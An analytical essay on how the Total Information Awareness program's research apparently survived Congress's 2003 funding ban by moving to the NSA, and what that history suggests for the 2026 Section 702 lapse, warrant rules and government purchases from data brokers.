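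Government Executive based its account of Stellar Wind's origin largely on testimony from Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time. After the attacks, Tenet asked Hayden whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not under his existing authority, then proposed to the White House that the agency monitor terrorists' communications into and out of the United States. Two days after Bush's order, he briefed about 80 employees who would do the work. The NSA was secretly gathering huge amounts of phone and internet data by mid-2002, before it began installing nodes on TIA's network in early 2003. The Section 215 program later continued Stellar Wind's collection of phone records under court orders.

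TIA could still have influenced how the NSA analyzed the data. The agency had found no technology that could both take in so much information in real time and pick out what mattered. Two former officials said the agency tried some of TIA's tools, apparently without telling Poindexter's staff. One said the tools crashed under the load.

That was an early test, and the NSA may have had more success later. Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, told National Journal that ARDA was interested in technology for analyzing large amounts of phone and email traffic. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the NSA had not used TIA's tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his program, but that he could not speak for what the agency did outside it. He thought the eavesdropping program could plausibly use such tools. None of this is evidence that the NSA used them, and Harris wrote that his documents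 did not show it.

The NSA and ARDA also had projects of their own. In the late 1990s the NSA developed ThinThread, a system for sorting intercepted emails and calls, and part of it ended up in the domestic surveillance program. In September 2002, a year before the ban, ARDA awarded $64 million in contracts for a program called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. Its software would typically have to handle a petabyte or more, which Sniffen put at fifty times the text in the Library of Congress. At least six of the contractors also worked for Poindexter.

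Sniffen called ARDA's program "separate but similar", and the ban did not affect it. Former officials told Government Executive that the program was a spin-off of Poindexter's work. If they were right, a program derived from TIA did exist at NSA headquarters, but it began before Congress acted and did not result from the transfer. The shared contractors are consistent with either account, since few research groups did this kind of work.

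In February 2006 a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts told National Journal that Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds". ARDA was then moving from the NSA to the office of the director of national intelligence, under the name Disruptive Technology Office. At the end of 2007 it became part of a new agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The office that had inherited TIA had therefore left the NSA years before Snowden's leaks.

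### The 2008 report of "essentially the same system"

The best evidence that the NSA rebuilt TIA is a Wall Street Journal article, *NSA's Domestic Spying Grows As Agency Sweeps Up Data* (Gorman, 2008), which reported that the agency "has been building essentially the same system". Current and former officials told Gorman that the NSA was monitoring records of emails, internet searches, bank transfers, credit card purchases, travel and phone calls, and using software to search them for suspicious patterns, such as five unrelated people repeatedly flying together. Two current officials said that the NSA's combined programs largely mirrored TIA but protected privacy less.

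This is much closer to Poindexter's plan than the Section 215 program or PRISM. It covers several kinds of everyday transactions, and the flight example is a search for a pattern that doesn't start from a suspect. But other officials in the same article described ordinary contact chaining from a lead, such as a phone number. Gorman also could not establish how many of these kinds of data the NSA analyzed together in one database. Her sources were anonymous, and the NSA said only that it followed the law.

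Gorman reported that some of TIA's research had shifted to the NSA's secret budget, where it would "bolster other data-sifting efforts". "When it got taken apart, it didn't get thrown away," a former official told her. Yet many of the programs she described were older than TIA. In the early 1990s, for example, the Treasury had given the NSA access to its database of financial transactions. The agency used it to pursue specific leads, and after September 11 also began searching it for suspicious patterns.

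The publicly known costs also suggest that TIA contributed a small part of what the NSA built. One official put the cost of the NSA's data-sifting at more than $1 billion, while the known contracts for Basketball's predecessor and for Topsail total less than $23 million. Other transfers may have remained secret.

The claim that TIA survived also became broader between 2006 and 2013, though the public evidence about the transfers hardly changed. In his February 2006 article, Harris wrote that two of TIA's most important components had moved. A few days later, in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, he said the two made up "the bulk of what TIA was". By 2013, he was telling Fresh Air simply that TIA's research had moved to the NSA, and others were writing that the program had never gone away.

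### William Binney's account

William Binney, who spent nearly forty years at the NSA, said in Democracy Now!'s *More Secrets on Growing State Surveillance*, from April 2012, that the government had put Poindexter forward "to test the waters in Congress" for something the NSA was already doing. By his account, the NSA's program came before TIA and could not have grown out of it.

Privacy SOS's piece *William Binney* interpreted Binney as saying that the NSA had already deployed TIA itself, and suggested that The New York Times correct its 2002 story describing the system as a plan. Binney's own claim was slightly more modest, that the process of "building that information about everybody" was under way.

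He was right that the NSA's collection came first and that very few members of Congress knew about it. But he offered no documents in the interview to support the claim that anyone used Poindexter as a test. He had also retired from the NSA in 2001, before DARPA set up Poindexter's office, so he could not have seen such a plan carried out from inside the agency.

Other testimony suggests that TIA was not a trial balloon. A former official close to both programs told Government Executive that Hayden kept his distance from TIA because he feared its publicity would lead people to ask what the NSA was doing. The agency's trouble with its data in 2002 also does not suggest that it already had a working version of what Poindexter was proposing.

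### Who in Congress knew

Any member of Congress could have known that some of the research would continue. The text of the law included the exemption for a classified program, and Senator Inouye had mentioned it on the Senate floor. In a second public law that fall, the Intelligence Authorization Act, Congress approved continued research on the kind of data mining Poindexter had envisioned and said that work on safeguards should go on at the same time, "not as an afterthought".

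The details were in the classified annex. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Technology Review article in which people who had seen the annex said it preserved funding for TIA's components if they moved to other agencies. If so, the legislators who wrote it intended the transfer, and ARDA was not defying them by taking over the projects. It is less clear whether the legislators also approved the new names or the end of the privacy work.

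Senator Wyden seems to have known that the exemption existed but not what it covered. When Congress passed the ban, he said that TIA would not target "Americans on American soil". That wording leaves room for surveillance of foreigners. In March 2004 his spokesman complained to Sniffen that Congress was not getting enough information about who was doing the research and where it was headed.

At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said they didn't know. Hayden, by then Negroponte's deputy, replied, "Senator, I would like to answer you in closed session." Harris took the reply to mean yes. Hayden had met Poindexter in 2002 and was running the NSA when it joined the test network.

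Wyden may have already known the answer when he asked the question, as he did when he questioned Clapper in public in 2013. If so, secrecy kept him from saying that he knew.

Two years later, members of the committee still disagreed about how much Congress had been told. Wyden told Gorman that the administration was bringing as much of TIA's philosophy as it could into its current programs, and that Congress had not discussed this enough. Kit Bond, the committee's senior Republican, replied that his colleagues had "ample opportunity for debate" behind closed doors.

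## How well does cutting off funds control a surveillance program?

A spending ban takes away a program's money without making the activity illegal. The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can go to prison, but they are almost never prosecuted. Enforcement depends mostly on an agency's own lawyers and budget staff, and on members of Congress who ask where the money went.

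TIA was vulnerable to this sort of ban because companies and universities did much of its research under contract. Doug Lenat, the president of Cycorp in Austin, Texas, told Sniffen that the closure of Poindexter's office had left his company with an "enormous seven-figure deficit".

A ban in an annual spending act also normally expires with the fiscal year unless its wording clearly makes it permanent, as the word "hereafter" would. Section 8131 has no such word. The phrase "this or any other Act" extended the ban to other budgets but, under the usual rule, not to later years. On that reading, the ban expired at the end of September 2004 unless Congress renewed it.

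### "Resounding victory" or "shell game"

When the Senate passed the final bill, Timothy Edgar, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, called it "a resounding victory for individual liberty" in the ACLU's *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*. The press release mentioned the exempt classified program, but added that the law prohibited its domestic use against Americans. It reported votes of 407–15 in the House and 95–0 in the Senate, but those were votes on the whole defense budget, so they are a poor measure of how many members objected to TIA. Opposition to TIA was still broad, and included the American Conservative Union and the Eagle Forum.

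Steven Aftergood, who called the affair a shell game, told Sniffen five months later that officials could claim they had ended TIA "while for all practical purposes the identical work is continuing".

There is a good case for Edgar's view. Poindexter's office closed, DARPA lost most of its projects, and nobody has shown that the renamed projects ever searched records of the public's purchases and travel. The law also restricted whom agencies could use the surviving tools against, which an ordinary budget cut would not have done. "Identical" was too strong, since the best-documented transfers were analysts' tools and a network for testing them.

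But Aftergood was right that much of the money had only changed hands, and the arrangement also favored secrecy. Poindexter lost his program after publishing his plans, while the NSA kept Stellar Wind, which it had disclosed to almost nobody in Congress. The privacy research, which was public, ended, but the prototype continued under a classified budget. There is no direct evidence that this taught officials to hide their programs, though Hayden had already been avoiding TIA because of its publicity.

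The ban left room for all this because it covered "any successor program" without defining one, so an agency's lawyers had to decide whether a new project counted. ARDA's own data-mining program would have been hard to classify as a successor because it began while TIA was still running.

The limits of the exemption were even harder to enforce, because only the classified annex described the exempt program. Members of Congress can usually read such annexes but cannot discuss them in public, and reporters and outside lawyers cannot read them. If ARDA had gone beyond the description, very few people could have noticed, let alone disclosed it.

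The negotiators loosened the limits further in their published statement. According to the Congressional Record, they said the agreement did not restrict the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget that paid for the NSA, from using analysis tools for counterterrorism. They did not repeat the rule that the tools be used only overseas or only against foreigners. The statute should prevail over the statement, but its limits apply only to "funds provided for" the exempt tools. An agency could have argued that the limits did not cover similar tools bought with other money.

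### Did the ban bind the NSA?

Section 8131 applied to every part of the federal government, so it bound the NSA. But Stellar Wind was nearly two years old when the ban became law and had its own authorization from the president, so it was not a successor to TIA in any ordinary sense. The NSA would probably have broken the law if it had used the exempt tools on Stellar Wind's data, which included Americans' calls and emails, but nobody has shown that it did.

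The blogger Marcy Wheeler argued more broadly in emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007) that a big problem with the wiretapping was that it "violated clear instructions from Congress". She supported this with a timeline that a reader had largely compiled. TSP, or Terrorist Surveillance Program, was the Bush administration's name for the part of Stellar Wind that it had acknowledged.

Her best evidence comes from July 17, 2003, when the administration briefed four leaders of the intelligence committees on the NSA program. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that day that Poindexter's project had "sprung to mind" and added to his concern about where the administration was heading. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. In Wheeler's chronology, the Senate voted unanimously the next day to block TIA's funding.

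At least one senator who knew about both programs thought they were alike, and secrecy kept him from telling his colleagues before they voted. This supports Wheeler's view that the NSA was doing the kind of thing Congress objected to, but it does not show that Congress had forbidden the NSA program. Most members could not have meant to end a program they had never heard of, and the ban they passed named Total Information Awareness instead.

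Wheeler's timeline continues to March 2004, when the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and his deputy, James Comey, doubted that they could certify the NSA program as legal. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, then visited Ashcroft in the hospital. The timeline puts these events after the ban but cites no official who invoked Section 8131. It also gives February 2004, a month before the hospital visit, as the date of the hearing at which Senator Wyden asked whether TIA's projects had moved elsewhere. The hearing was in February 2006, and the error makes the connection between the ban and the legal dispute look closer than it was.

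According to records the government later declassified, the dispute arose mainly from the NSA's bulk collection of internet metadata. A conflict with surveillance law is enough to explain the dispute, even if the spending ban played no part. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 already made it a crime for officials to wiretap outside the procedures Congress had set. The administration had claimed that the president could authorize Stellar Wind despite that law, so a clause in a spending bill was unlikely to stop officials from running the program.

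### Banning a practice

In July 2013, after Snowden's leaks, Representatives Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defense spending bill that would have cut off money for a surveillance practice, whatever the program was called. Richelson writes that it would have barred the use of funds to carry out any FISA order that did not limit collection to data about someone under investigation. The Verizon order could not have met that condition.

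The House rejected the Amash amendment by 217 to 205, so seven members could have reversed the result by switching their votes. Even if it had passed the House, it would have faced strong resistance in the Senate and from the president, because the White House, Clapper and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had all objected. The amendment also applied only to surveillance under court orders, so it would not have covered a program like Stellar Wind, which began without any.

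In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's claim that Section 215 allowed the mass collection of phone records. Later that year Congress changed the law by passing the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the indiscriminate collection. But Schneier and Cohn (2026) point out in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that the act still let the government collect a tremendous number of domestic phone records.

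Under the new system the phone companies kept their records, and the NSA asked for those within two hops of a number the court had approved. In 2017 the NSA received more than 530 million call records, some of them duplicates, on about 40 targets. In 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the new system, because some companies had sent records it had no right to receive. In early 2019 it stopped the program, after weighing the intelligence it produced against its cost and these problems.

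Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew it, though investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier. The lapse did not end the phone program, which the NSA had already shut down. The USA FREEDOM Act had done more, because it banned bulk collection for as long as the law stood, and Congress did not have to renew the ban in each year's budget. Neither measure ended Section 702 surveillance or the NSA's collection abroad under presidential orders.

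### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702, the legal basis for PRISM, lapsed on June 12, 2026, because this time its supporters could not get a majority to extend it. The law had an expiry date, so it lapsed without Congress voting to end it. An expiry date means that a program needs a majority to continue, so its opponents don't need the majority that a spending ban would require.

*Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) recounts that in April, lawmakers from both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant to read Americans' messages, and the surveillance law's supporters won only a ten-day extension. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).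 Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported on June 11 that the House had left for a recess without passing a short extension.

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. Lawmakers and their aides say the court approved a year of collection in March 2026. According to Sledge, that approval ends on March 17, 2027, nine months after the lapse.

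After that date, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Intelligence officials estimated that they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), nearly four times as many as in 2013. Each application requires a sworn statement of facts and the attorney general's approval, so the agencies could hardly replace the program with individual orders. According to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

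An executive order may offer another way around the lapse. On June 6, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft one, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The surveillance would then rest on the president's authority, as Stellar Wind did in 2001.

The law's supporters want to renew it before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly, because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge next year. More than 25 advocacy groups asked Congress on November 12 to keep the renewal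 out of the defense bill, and Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include it in the bill.

### The warrant question

Wyden's side backs the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). Under the bill, agencies would need a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications, except in emergencies. The NSA could still collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The bill therefore restricts how officials may use data they already have, which the 2003 ban did only for the exempt tools.

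By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Officials called the last change a slight increase, although it was about a third. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the true number might be much higher, because the FBI had not tracked all its searches. She also objected to the 2024 renewal of Section 702, which greatly widened the range of companies and organizations the government can compel to help.

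Opponents of a warrant rule say it would slow urgent investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that if the government has good reason to suspect an American, it can probably meet the standard for a warrant. This is a fair answer for suspects, but a weaker one at the start of an inquiry, when an analyst may have only a name and wants to find out whether it matters. However, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2023 that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the whole program.

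The courts may settle part of this. In 2019 an appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that, under the Fourth Amendment, searching the data is a separate event from collecting it. In February 2025 the district court in the case ruled that a search for an American's communications generally requires a warrant. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is on appeal again.

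### Data for sale

A warrant rule for Section 702 would not by itself stop agencies from buying information on Americans from data brokers. Schneier and Cohn note that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the bureau buys such information and intends to continue. Brokers collect and resell personal data, including some of the everyday records Poindexter wanted to search. The groups that wrote to Congress in November also asked it to close this loophole.

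A ban on one named program is much less effective when agencies can buy the data and software they need. In 2003 Congress could find TIA in DARPA's budget and list its components, some of which, such as machine translation, were still hard research problems. Agencies can now buy translation, face recognition and text analysis as ordinary products. An agency could build something like Poindexter's search from purchased data and general-purpose software, with no research program for Congress to name.

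Agencies can also find new uses for existing systems. *Ordinary Origins* (Sharma, 2026) describes how data-sharing systems that the government built for security after 9/11 became the infrastructure for automated immigration enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that advances in AI make legal protections more urgent, because software can analyze the communications that agencies already hold. Matthew Guariglia urged governments in his testimony not to adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Such safeguards could apply to any program that used the technology.

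Still, a funding ban might work better against data purchases than it did against TIA. The government can order a phone company to hand over records, but a broker expects to be paid. A law that forbade spending money on Americans' data without a warrant would describe the practice and cut off the money it requires. The law would have to cover classified budgets too, and someone outside the agencies would need to check the contracts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which explained the NSA's programs to the public in its 2014 reports, can no longer issue new critical oversight reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.
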